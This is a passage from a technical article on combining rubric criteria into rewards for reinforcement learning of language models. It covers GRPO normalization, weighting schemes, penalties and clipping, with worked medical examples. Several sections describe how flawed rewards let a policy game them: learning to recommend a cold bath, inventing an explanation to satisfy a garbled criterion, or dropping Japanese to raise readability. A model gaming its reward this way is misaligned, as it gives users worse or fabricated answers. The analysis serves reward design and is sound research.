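For uncorrelated components, this reduces to $\sigma_i / \sigma$. A yes-or-no criterion that the policy meets with probability $p_i$ has $\sigma_i = w_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, leaving out the constant $W$. This is 0.7 for a criterion with a weight of 5 and a pass rate of 98%, and 1.0 for one with a weight of 2 and a pass rate of 50%, so the criterion with the smaller weight has more influence. In 72% of groups of 16 answers, every answer would meet the first criterion, and it would have no influence. This is sensible insofar as the policy has little left to learn about that criterion, but less so if the 2% of answers that fail it are the dangerous ones.

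When several rubric criteria reward nearly the same thing, the covariances in the formula give each one more influence, so a rubric with three versions of one requirement counts it about three times. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that the same covariances enter GRPO's denominator. Positively correlated rewards make the denominator larger, which shrinks all advantages in the group by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking.

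Differences in how much rewards vary can defeat the purpose of a task. Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In the training curves for one of these models, the readability reward consistently varied more than the accuracy reward. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. On the test set, its average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

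Graded verdicts add another source of unequal influence, because a judge scores some criteria more decisively than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's coefficient in the expected reward is its weight times the gap between the average scores of answers that truly meet it and answers that do not. Rescaling the scores to make all gaps equal does not always improve the ranking. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, the share of groups that a Mistral-7B judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the errors in that criterion's scores.

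### Normalizing each reward separately

The separate advantages in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, can break ties such as the one between Answers 1 and 2. With weights, they add up to

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\, \frac{v_{ij} - \bar v_j}{\text{std}_j}$$

A further normalization across the whole batch keeps the size of the advantages stable as the number of rewards grows. Ichihara and colleagues proposed the same separate normalization a few months earlier, without weights or the batch step. They prove that each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, whatever its original spread. In the translation task, an outside judge preferred the trained Llama model's output to the untrained model's in 68.8% of comparisons when training used separate normalization, and in 35.6% when it used GRPO.

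If we treat each criterion in the fever group as a reward, weighted by its share of the total weight, the formula gives the four answers −0.18, −0.28, +0.18 and +0.28 before any batch normalization. This breaks both ties in the right direction. Answer 1, which mentions only urgent care, now beats Answer 2, which omits it, and Answer 4, which leaves out the cold bath, beats Answer 3, which recommends it. Answer 2 is the only one to omit urgent care, and Answer 3 is the only one to recommend the bath. When only one answer differs from the rest on a criterion, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the difference.

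The same effect can do harm because it depends on a criterion's rarity, not its importance. Suppose that 15 of 16 answers mention fluids, a criterion with a weight of 1. The standard deviation is 0.24, so passing instead of failing is worth 4.1 before the batch step. For a criterion of weight 2 that splits the group evenly, the difference is worth 4.0. If the single failure is the judge's mistake, one wrong verdict on a minor point outweighs a real difference on a criterion with twice the weight. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training for agents, proves that in ordinary GRPO the lower bound on the noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. Normalizing every criterion separately should expose each of them to a similar problem, although the proof does not cover that case.

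Some methods guard against it. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each criterion separately but gives no credit for criteria it classes as inactive. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stretches each criterion's scores within the group, because a text-recognition answer with one mistake and one with ten can both score above 0.9. To limit the stretching, it gives the best answer at most half credit when every answer in the group falls below a threshold, so that a failed answer isn't scored as a success.

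The experimental results for separate normalization are mixed. In *GDPO*'s tool-calling tests, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with separate normalization and 30.2% with GRPO, while correct formatting rose from 76.3% with GRPO to 80.7%, all averaged over five runs. When *GDPO* instead removed the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the required format. In the mathematics experiment, separate normalization raised AIME accuracy over GRPO by 6.3, 2.9 and 2.3 percentage points for three models. All three still scored below their untrained versions, which had exceeded the length limit in 71% to 92% of their answers.

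Hu and colleagues independently tested *GDPO*'s method on programming, with seven reward components and models of four sizes. Averaged over four benchmarks, the method was within 0.2 points of GRPO at three sizes and 1.6 points better at the largest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training runs, records four failures with variants of the method. One run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the failures are weak evidence against the method itself. Still, it is plausible that, as the account concludes, normalizing every reward separately diluted the signal for correctness. With five uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, correctness would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. *What Broke & Why* recommends giving the auxiliary rewards only when the answer is correct.

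Rubrics with many criteria may benefit more from normalizing sets of related criteria. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that a model's total rubric score rose during training on chat prompts while its score on conciseness criteria steadily fell. They sorted the criteria into broad dimensions such as factual reliability and communication style, normalized each dimension within the group and averaged the results with equal weights. Late in training, scores were higher than with the plain rubric reward by 5.1 points on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, 9.0 on the science test GPQA Diamond and 1.9 on HealthBench. The gain was smallest with the medical rubrics, which were already the most balanced. The method also discards the rubric's weights between dimensions, so these comparisons do not show how much of the gain comes from normalization.

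### What no set of weights can select

Some kinds of answer can never earn the highest weighted sum, whatever the effective weights. Suppose a judge grades completeness and brevity from 0 to 1, and the policy can write three kinds of answer: an exhaustive one that scores (1, 0), a curt one that scores (0, 1) and a balanced one that scores (0.45, 0.45). If completeness has weight $w$ and brevity $1 - w$, the rewards are $w$, $1 - w$ and 0.45. Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is at least 0.5, so the balanced answer never earns the highest reward. Under the minimum rule, the rewards are 0, 0 and 0.45, so the balanced answer earns the most.

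On a graph with one criterion on each axis, all profiles with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The best answer is the last available profile that this line touches as it moves outward. The balanced profile lies below the segment joining the other two, so the line always passes it before reaching at least one of them. A balanced answer at (0.55, 0.55) would lie above the segment, but it would still lose to one of the extremes unless $w$ were between 0.45 and 0.55.

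GRPO can turn this small disadvantage into a strong push. Suppose a group contains three extreme answers and one balanced one. With equal weights, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45, and the balanced answer receives an advantage of −1.73. Under the minimum rule, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.45, and its advantage is +1.73, which reverses the direction of the update without changing its size.

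This does not make the minimum a good training reward in general. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with fixed weighted sums for three models, using graded verdicts and rewards based on pairwise comparisons of answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.6 over six benchmarks with the minimum and 43.5 with uniform weights. For the two larger models, the minimum scored about four points lower. It likely did worse because it depends on a single score, including any error in that score. The paper's own method keeps the sum and shifts weight during training towards criteria with room for improvement.

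### Average rewards and average verdicts

A policy can also look balanced on average without producing any balanced answers. Suppose it writes the exhaustive answer half the time and the curt one the other half. Its average verdicts are (0.5, 0.5), which are higher on both criteria than those of a policy that always writes the balanced answer, even though each of its answers completely fails one criterion.

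Whether the reward detects this depends on the order of two steps. If $f$ is the aggregation rule and $v$ the list of verdicts on an answer, we can compute the average reward $\mathbb{E}[f(v)]$ or the reward for the average verdicts $f(\mathbb{E}[v])$. For a weighted sum without clipping, the two are always equal. For the minimum they are not:

| Policy | Average of the minimums | Minimum of the averages |
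|---|---|---|
| Alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A developer who wants each user to get a balanced answer needs to apply the rule to each answer before averaging, as in the first column. GRPO does this as long as each answer's reward depends only on its own verdicts. But if the developer monitors the average pass rate for each criterion, or uses those rates to adjust the weights, the alternating policy would appear to need no correction.

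The pass rate on each criterion doesn't determine how often an answer meets all of them. A policy that meets each of three yes-or-no criteria in 90% of its answers will meet all three in about 73% of them if the criteria are independent. That share can be as high as 90% if the failures always coincide, or as low as 70% if they never do. The average weighted sum is the same in all three cases.

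## Who sets the weights, and how much do they matter?

A developer can ask experts for the weights, convert them from labels such as "essential", fit them to ranked answers or let them change during training. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, faithful weights often require manual calibration or extra supervision, and many methods have neither and weight every criterion equally. How much equal weighting hurts the reward depends on how the criteria relate to each other.

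### Numbers written by experts

The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria also assigned points to each one. Under GRPO, such points don't need a common scale across prompts, but a physician has to get the ratios within each rubric right, and few people are used to expressing trade-offs as ratios.

Long rubrics make this harder. PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers, and its rubrics average several hundred requirements per paper. Each rubric is a tree. The root stands for the whole replication, and the branches divide it into smaller and smaller parts, down to leaves that a judge can mark as pass or fail. The authors of a rubric weight each node only against its siblings, and a node's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. A leaf's weight in the total is therefore the product of the shares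 along the path from the root:

$$W_{\text{leaf}} = \prod_{v\, \in\, \text{path}} \frac{w_v}{\sum_{u} w_u}$$

where the sum runs over $v$ and its siblings. Suppose a rubric has two branches with weights of 3 and 1, and the first branch has three leaves with weights of 2, 1 and 1. The first leaf carries 3/4 × 2/4 = 37.5% of the total.

A tree limits double counting, because several versions of one requirement share the weight of their branch. But a leaf loses weight whenever someone adds more leaves beside it. If the author splits the third leaf above into five, each with a weight of 1, the first leaf drops to 3/4 × 2/8, or about 19%, although it is as important as before.

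### Labels converted into numbers

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the rubrics from reference answers and give every criterion a label and a number. For the weighted sum, they ignored the numbers and assigned each label a weight they chose themselves. The last two columns cover their 20,166 medical rubrics, which average 7.5 criteria each. The shares of weight are calculated from the other figures.

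| Label | Meaning | Number from the rubric writer | Weight in training | Share of criteria | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | critical facts or safety checks | 5 | 1.0 | 31% | 42% |
| Important | key reasoning, completeness, clarity | 3 to 4 | 0.7 | 34% | 33% |
| Optional | helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.3 | 22% | 9% |
| Pitfall | common mistakes or omissions | −1 or −2 | 0.9 | 13% | 16% |

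The conversion increases the magnitude of a pitfall's weight relative to an essential criterion's, from at most two fifths in the written numbers to nine tenths in training. One rubric from the dataset is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. It has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so its training weights add up to 5.3.

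The instructions also tell the rubric writer that an answer missing an essential element is invalid. That rule describes a gate, which a weight of 1.0 in a sum cannot enforce. In the bicarbonate rubric, one essential criterion requires a safe dose for the first four hours. An answer that omits the dose but meets the other six criteria still scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubrics before training and tested the resulting models on 1,000 HealthBench prompts:

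| Rubric used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| All criteria, with category labels | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without category labels | 38.8% |
| No pitfall criteria | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The evidence is too weak to conclude that importance labels do harm. The results come without any measure of uncertainty. If we assume that scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of 0.8 points, before counting any variation between training runs. The lead of 1.6 points could easily be noise.

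Gunjal and colleagues also do not state which aggregation rule this ablation used. Their other comparison of rubrics on the same 1,000 prompts used holistic judgment, so this one may have as well. In that case, removing the labels only hid words such as "essential" and "optional" from the judge, and the weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 played no part. With a weighted sum, removing the labels would presumably make all the weights equal, and only that experiment would test the tiers.

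Removing the pitfalls may have left the score unchanged simply because of how they were worded. Although Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase faults positively, their prompt for writing medical rubrics tells the model to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric starts with "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". With a weighted sum, a judge that took this literally would award 0.9 points to a response that left out the warning. If some pitfalls rewarded faults and others rewarded avoiding them, removing them all might well make no difference.

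### Weights fitted to rankings

People who struggle to put numbers on criteria may still be able to say which of two answers is better, and a developer can work backwards from such rankings to the weights. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI did this for safety training in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Their judge estimated the probability that short statements about an answer were true, e.g. that it contains an apology or judgmental language. Depending on the kind of response they wanted, they used 18 to 23 features $\phi_i$ based on these probabilities and added their weighted sum to the score of an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness:

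$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i$$

The rankings came from written rules, so this was not a fit to human preferences. For a request that the model should refuse, the rules placed a short, polite refusal above a judgmental one and both above an answer with the forbidden content. A model wrote four answers of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. For every pair in which answer $a$ should beat answer $b$, the fit then tried to minimize

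$$\max\left(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\right)$$

This loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to an answer with forbidden content and 0.5 to a polite refusal. The weighted features must then favor the refusal by at least 2.5 points to bring the loss to zero. Fitting the weights thus sets how much the safety rules count relative to the helpfulness score, which nobody could judge by intuition because the score's scale is arbitrary.

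Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. Mu and colleagues could test the weights before reinforcement learning by counting how often a worse answer outscored the ideal one on held-out prompts. In human evaluations of their largest models, the one trained with these rewards avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of answers and needless refusals in 97.0%. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. The comparison covers the whole method, including extra fine-tuning data, so it does not isolate the benefit of fitting the weights.

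Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, fitted weights to a much longer list of criteria. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a document on how the models should behave, into 329 criteria. They kept 89 for their experiments, mostly because the rest hardly ever distinguished one answer from another. Three open models each ranked sample answers using the constitution as a guide, and the researchers used a linear fit to find the weights that best predicted the rankings.

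The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Fitting weights to rankings reproduces the rankings' faults as well as their priorities. This fault was easy to see because the criterion had a name, and Gaebler and colleagues replaced the weight with a penalty. After training, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. A version of the fit that prevented any weight from having the wrong sign gave similar results overall.

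The list of criteria also limits which faults the fitted weights can learn. Gaebler and colleagues added gender bias to the preference labels for a job-recommendation task. Conventional reward models passed the bias on to the models trained with them, but rubric-based rewards passed on little of it. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but none that could reward favoring a particular group.

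### Why equal weights often do as well

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they predicted outcomes such as students' grades from several test scores. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), the statistician Howard Wainer argued that equal weights can replace carefully estimated ones with little loss of accuracy. Equal weights also tend to hold up better on new data because they do not fit the noise in the old data. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes similarly argued that choosing the right variables and knowing the direction of their effects matter more than finding the exact weights.

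The reason is that two weighted sums of the same verdicts share most of their variation. Suppose that $n$ criteria vary equally across the answers to a prompt, and that each pair of them has the correlation $\rho$. The correlation between the weighted reward and the equally weighted one is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,\left(1 + (n-1)\rho\right)}{1 - \rho + n\rho c}} \qquad \text{with} \qquad c = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{n \sum_j w_j^2}$$

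The value of $c$ is 1 for equal weights and falls as they become more unequal. For the seven criteria in the bicarbonate rubric, $c$ is about 0.92, which gives these results:

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between tiered and equally weighted rewards |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.96 |
| −0.1 | 0.90 |
| −0.15 | 0.70 |

If the criteria are positively correlated, an answer that meets one tends to meet the others, so nearly any set of positive weights ranks the answers in much the same order. Even if the criteria are independent, the weight tiers hardly change the reward. The weights would have to be far more unequal to matter much. With a weight of 10 on one criterion and 1 on each of the other six, the correlation between the weighted reward and an equally weighted one is 0.59 for independent criteria.

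The last row of the table is close to the limit, because seven criteria cannot all have pairwise correlations below −1/6. Near that limit, meeting one criterion tends to mean failing another. These successes and failures largely cancel out in the part of each sum that weights all criteria equally, so much of the remaining variation comes from the differences between the weights.

This theory may not hold during training, because Wainer and Dawes dealt with predictions about a given set of people, whereas a policy moves towards whatever answers score highest. Two sets of weights can agree on almost all of the policy's current answers and still lead it to different ones later. The correlations between criteria may also change during training, as scores on easy criteria stop varying and criteria that are hard to meet together account for more of the differences between answers.

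### When criteria conflict

When two criteria vary equally and no answer can meet both, the one with the larger weight decides every comparison. Answers 1 and 2 to the fever question are close to this case, since one extra point for urgent care breaks their tie.

Gaebler and colleagues show the effect in trained models. They deliberately chose requests for which the more helpful of two answers was also the less safe one. Then they varied the weight on helpfulness and kept the others fixed. For each setting, they picked the highest-scoring answer to every prompt from the same pool of candidates and fine-tuned the model on those answers. A higher weight made all three models more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request excluded from training.

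Gaebler and colleagues could also move the models from liberal to conservative positions by shifting weight from one side's arguments to the other's. Harmfulness stayed fairly stable, so changing a weight mostly affected the competing criteria. But choosing from a fixed pool is a milder form of optimization than reinforcement learning, and they leave open whether stronger optimization would lead to reward hacking.

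For a developer with little time to spend on weights, it would make sense to sample some answers, look for criteria whose verdicts are negatively correlated, and choose the ratios between their weights carefully. The exact weights of the other criteria are unlikely to matter as much.

### Weights that follow the model's progress

Fixed weights also ignore how far the policy has come. In *Focal Reward*, Huang and colleagues reduce the weight of a criterion as the policy masters it. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs, scoring each answer on every criterion from 0 to 10. The method then proceeds as follows:

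1. It calculates a first set of rewards $R_i$ with the original weights $w_k$. An answer gains 2 points for each rival that it beats by a weighted margin of at least 1, gains 1 point for a narrower win, and loses the same amounts for defeats.
2. It estimates how saturated each criterion is among the high-reward answers. If $\bar s_{ik}$ is answer $i$'s average score on criterion $k$, the saturation is

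$$P_k = \frac{1}{10}\sum_i r_i\, \bar s_{ik} \qquad \text{with} \qquad r_i = \frac{e^{R_i/T}}{\sum_m e^{R_m/T}}$$

3. It multiplies each weight by a power of the remaining headroom, $(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^\gamma$, where $\epsilon$ is a smoothing constant.
4. It rescales the weights to their original total and calculates the final rewards from the same scores.

Huang and colleagues set $T$ to 10 and $\gamma$ to 2. Suppose two criteria have equal weights of 1 and saturations of 0.9 and 0.5. If we ignore $\epsilon$, the factors are 0.01 and 0.25, and the rescaled weights are 0.08 and 1.92. Squaring the headroom turns a fivefold difference into a 25-fold difference in weight.

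The second step gives high-reward answers more influence, in order to detect when an answer earns a high reward despite failing a criterion. Suppose seven answers score 10 on a criterion and the eighth scores 0. A plain average would give a saturation of 0.875 and a factor of 0.016. But if the eighth answer clearly beats the other seven, which tie among themselves, it receives 41% of the influence. The saturation then drops to 0.59, and the factor rises to 0.17, about 11 times as much. Huang and colleagues describe a prompt that asked for role play in the first person. With fixed weights, a fluent, detailed answer ranked highly although it did not use the first person.

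They trained three Qwen models on 10,000 general prompts and, separately, on 10,000 scientific prompts. They compared the method with equal weights, "prior" weights predicted by GPT-4o, the minimum score, and a veto based on hard rules. All of these ways of combining scores used the same judge and rubrics. The table gives the averages over six benchmarks.

| Aggregation rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
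|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Prior weights | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward, from prior weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Equal weights score between 0.2 points higher and 0.9 points lower than prior weights, a small difference that fits the equal-weight theory. Focal Reward beats the better of the two by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Huang and colleagues write that it wins all 18 model-benchmark comparisons, which is true if one takes the better of its two versions each time. The version that starts from equal weights loses one comparison, for Qwen3-8B on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard. The averages have no error bars, so the smaller gains are uncertain, though the consistency of the gains supports the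 method.

Part of the gain may come from correcting the prior weights. GPT-4o put about 30% of the total weight on the fifth of criteria with the least headroom. Focal Reward cut that share to about 6% and gave about 38% to the fifth with the most headroom. The pass rate was 5 to 10 percentage points higher than with fixed weights on criteria where the untrained models scored poorly, and it changed by less than one point on easy criteria.

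A test with Qwen2.5-7B on the four general benchmarks suggests that the method depends on updating the weights. The full method averaged 48.6. When Huang and colleagues calculated the focal weights, which target the model's weaknesses, only once and then froze them, the average fell to 46.0, no better than the 46.1 for equal weights. Using a plain average in the second step gave 46.7.

### Criteria that stay unmet for the wrong reasons

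Focal Reward treats headroom as a sign that the policy has something left to learn. But a criterion can also stay unmet because it is impossible or badly written, and then the method keeps giving it weight for as long as the flaw remains.

If every answer fails such a criterion in the same way, the criterion adds nothing to the differences between answers, so no comparison changes direction, although some clear wins may become narrow. Noise in the judge's scores is more dangerous. Suppose three criteria start with weights of 1/3 each, the policy cannot meet the first, and the other two have saturations of 0.8. After reweighting, the first has 93% of the weight and the others have under 4% each. If the judge then scores one failed attempt at the first criterion a single point above another, the total moves by 0.93 points. A real lead of two points on both of the other criteria moves it by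 only 0.15.

Some faulty criteria can be met only by writing a worse answer. The training data of Gunjal and colleagues includes a science question about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably a garbled form of "emulsifiers". An important criterion in the rubric requires an explanation of how immulcifiers work. An answer that invents an explanation could pass this criterion, while an honest answer that questions the term could fail it. Huang and colleagues used a different dataset, but on a prompt like this one, their method would increasingly emphasize the criterion until the policy learned to invent an explanation.

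A strict judge can increase the weight of even a sound criterion for no good reason. Huang and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all scores on one criterion leaves every comparison under the original weights unchanged but shifts the estimated saturation. If a judge takes two points off every answer on a criterion with a saturation of 0.8, the headroom doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and the factor in the third step quadruples. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits the judge's biases and may amplify them.

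They also prove that multiplying the original weights by a power of the headroom is the best choice in a simplified model of training. But the model assumes that the useful signal from a criterion grows with its headroom in exactly this way. A broken criterion violates that assumption, so the theorem doesn't answer the objection, and none of the ablations adds faulty criteria. A developer could instead track each criterion's pass rate during training. The pass rate on a hard but sensible criterion should begin to rise at some point, so a person should review any criterion whose pass rate stays flat while its weight grows.

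The opposite problem arises with criteria that the policy almost always meets. Suppose seven of eight answers avoid a dangerous recommendation and the eighth, which is otherwise average, contains it. With a saturation of roughly 0.875, the criterion keeps about a sixteenth of the weight it would have at 0.5. The separate normalization in *GDPO* instead enlarges the difference when only one answer in the group fails. Fading out a mastered criterion is sensible for matters of style, but for a rare, serious fault it removes most of the penalty just when the fault appears. Such a criterion would need a minimum weight that the reweighting cannot lower.

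## How should penalties for bad behaviour enter the score?

A minimum weight stops a penalty from fading out during training, but a developer still has to choose the penalty's size and how it enters the formula. A developer can write a fault into a rubric in two ways. A penalty criterion, such as N in the fever rubric, describes the fault ("recommends a cold bath") and subtracts points when it is present. An avoidance criterion describes the fault's absence ("does not recommend a cold bath") and gives points to every answer without the fault.

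### Subtracting for a fault or paying for its absence

Let $e_k$ be 1 if an answer commits fault $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_k$ be the number of points assigned to that fault. A penalty criterion adds $-p_k e_k$ to the score, and an avoidance criterion adds $p_k(1 - e_k) = p_k - p_k e_k$. The two differ by the constant $p_k$, so in an unnormalized sum each answer's advantage is the same under either criterion.

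Normalization puts them on different scales. Let $S$ be the points an answer earns from the desirable criteria and $W$ the most it could earn from them. Let $E$ be the points for the faults it commits and $P$ the points for all faults in the rubric. The two rewards are

$$R_{\text{penalty}} = \frac{S - E}{W} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{avoidance}} = \frac{S + P - E}{W + P}$$

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the avoidance formula, which always gives a score between 0 and 1. In the fever rubric, $W$ is 10 and $P$ is 3.

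| Answer | Penalty formula | Avoidance formula |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care only | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| All four desirable points and a cold bath | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| A cold bath only | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Empty | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The avoidance formula gives an empty answer 0.23 for avoiding a fault it had no chance to commit. If the rubric listed 30 points of faults, an empty answer would score 0.75, and a perfect answer would score only 0.25 more.

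In ordinary GRPO, rewarding a response for avoiding bad behaviour does no harm by itself. For any one prompt, the avoidance reward is the penalty reward times $W/(W+P)$ plus a constant, and both the scaling and the constant cancel in the advantage. They do affect training if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or if the developer adds another reward or discards prompts whose average reward is too high.

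Fixed rewards for special cases cause the same problem. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives −0.5 to any run that hits the token limit. Finished runs get their rubric score, minus 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning. So a finished run without reasoning scores lower than an unfinished one if it earns less than 0.1 from the rubric. Adding a constant to the rubric score would change that comparison.

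*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) draws on both formulas. It converts every verdict so that 1 means good behavior, then subtracts the total weight of the faults and divides by $W$. The result equals the penalty formula, and an empty answer again scores zero.

### HealthBench's scoring formula

HealthBench uses the penalty formula, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, the official procedure first gives each conversation its score $R_{\text{penalty}}$, dividing by the positive points only. If $\bar R$ is the plain average of these scores, the model's result is

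$$100 \cdot \min\left(1,\ \max(0,\ \bar R)\right)$$

The minimum and maximum clip the average, so that a negative one becomes 0. Every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has.

Published descriptions of that last step differ. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips the score of each response. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, and *InclusionMed* (2026), on a medical benchmark, report results on later HealthBench variants and clip only the mean, after adjusting for answer length. If three conversations score 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, clipping only the mean gives 0.20, while clipping each score before averaging gives 0.40.

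*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, doesn't clip scores. Its stated reason is that a wrong answer with added fabrications is misleading, which is worse than being unhelpful.

### What clipping does in training

In training, each answer needs its own reward, so a developer who wants to avoid negative rewards has to clip each answer's score separately. Fan and Yoon clip each answer's rubric score to between 0 and 1.

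All answers below the floor then get the same score. Suppose the fever rubric had a second penalty criterion, worth −5, for recommending aspirin. An answer that covers the thermometer and fluids but recommends a cold bath has 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 points. If it also recommends aspirin, it drops to −5, but clipping brings it back to 0, so the additional harm doesn't lower the reward. Removing the cold bath from this answer raises it from −5 to −2, which clipping also turns into 0, so a partial repair doesn't raise the reward either. If every answer in a group is at or below the floor, all advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompts on which it does worst.

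Clipping negative scores to zero also rewards risk-taking. A policy that scores 0.5 on half of its answers and −0.5 on the other half averages 0 without clipping. With clipping, it averages 0.25 and beats a policy that always scores 0.2. Limited liability creates a similar incentive in business, because owners keep the profits of a risky venture but don't bear all of its losses.

There is a reasonable case for a floor, because one terrible answer can shrink the differences between the others after normalization. In a group with rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and −1, the advantages of the best and third-best answers are 0.72 and 0.43. Clipping the −1 to 0 makes them 0.93 and 0.19, so the update distinguishes much more clearly between decent answers. A developer who wants this effect could compress negative scores instead of clipping them, e.g. by dividing them by four, which keeps worse answers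 below bad ones.

The avoidance formula never goes below zero, so a floor at zero does not affect it. With the penalty formula, the floor gives an answer that recommends only a cold bath the same score as an empty answer, whereas with the avoidance formula the empty answer still scores 0.23 higher. The floor therefore makes the two formulas produce different advantages, even in ordinary GRPO.

### How large a penalty has to be

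Any set of desirable criteria worth at least as much as a penalty can buy it back. In the fever rubric, the thermometer and fluids (A and D) are worth 3 points and exactly offset the cold bath. So do the aspirin warning and fluids (B and D), which is why Answer 3 ties with Answer 4. To prevent this, the penalty must exceed the combined weight of the criteria that should not make up for the fault. If $O$ is the set of those criteria,

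$$p_k > \sum_{j \in O} w_j$$

The three extras A, B and D add up to 5, so a penalty of 6 is enough to outweigh them. Answer 3 then scores 0.4 instead of 0.7, and its advantage changes from +1 to −1.15. If even the instruction to seek urgent care should not make up for recommending a cold bath, the penalty must exceed 10, and every answer that recommends one then scores below an empty answer.

However, a penalty of 6 gives −1 points to an answer that tells the parent to seek urgent care but also recommends a cold bath, one fewer than an empty answer gets. Most people would presumably rather the parent heard about urgent care. The penalty must be less than 5, the weight of C, to rank this answer above an empty one, but more than 5 to keep the extras from offsetting the penalty. No penalty meets both conditions, but one of 5.5 would if C had a weight of 6. The right size for a penalty therefore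 depends on the rest of the rubric, and adding optional criteria later weakens every penalty already in it.

The weights in use often fall short of this standard. HealthBench caps a penalty at 10 points, so meeting any two desirable criteria worth 5 points each would offset the most serious fault the scale allows. In the training weights of Gunjal and colleagues, one essential criterion outweighs a pitfall, and so do one important and one optional criterion together. Fan and Yoon start with weights of 4 for "nice to have", 5 for "should have", 6 for "must have" and 8 for a contraindication, and their method preserves this order while it adjusts the weights. A single nice-to-have can therefore never outweigh a contraindication, but two of them offset it at the starting weights.

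According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a response can offset an additive deduction by earning more points elsewhere. The gates in the next section prevent this. Some, such as the one in *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models to describe images faithfully, give no reward for compliance.

### When wording and sign disagree

All of this assumes that criteria describing good behavior have positive weights and criteria describing bad behavior have negative ones. If either sign is reversed and the judge reads the criterion literally, the score rewards the wrong behavior.

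| Wording | Weight −3 | Weight +3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Recommends a cold bath" | the fault loses points | the fault earns points |
| "Does not recommend a cold bath" | avoiding the fault loses points | avoiding the fault earns points |

Suppose someone rewords N as "does not recommend a cold bath" but leaves the weight at −3. Answers 1, 2 and 4 then lose three points for good behavior and score 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, while Answer 3 scores a perfect 1. Answer 3's advantage rises to +1.68 and the other three advantages are negative, so the policy learns to recommend cold baths.

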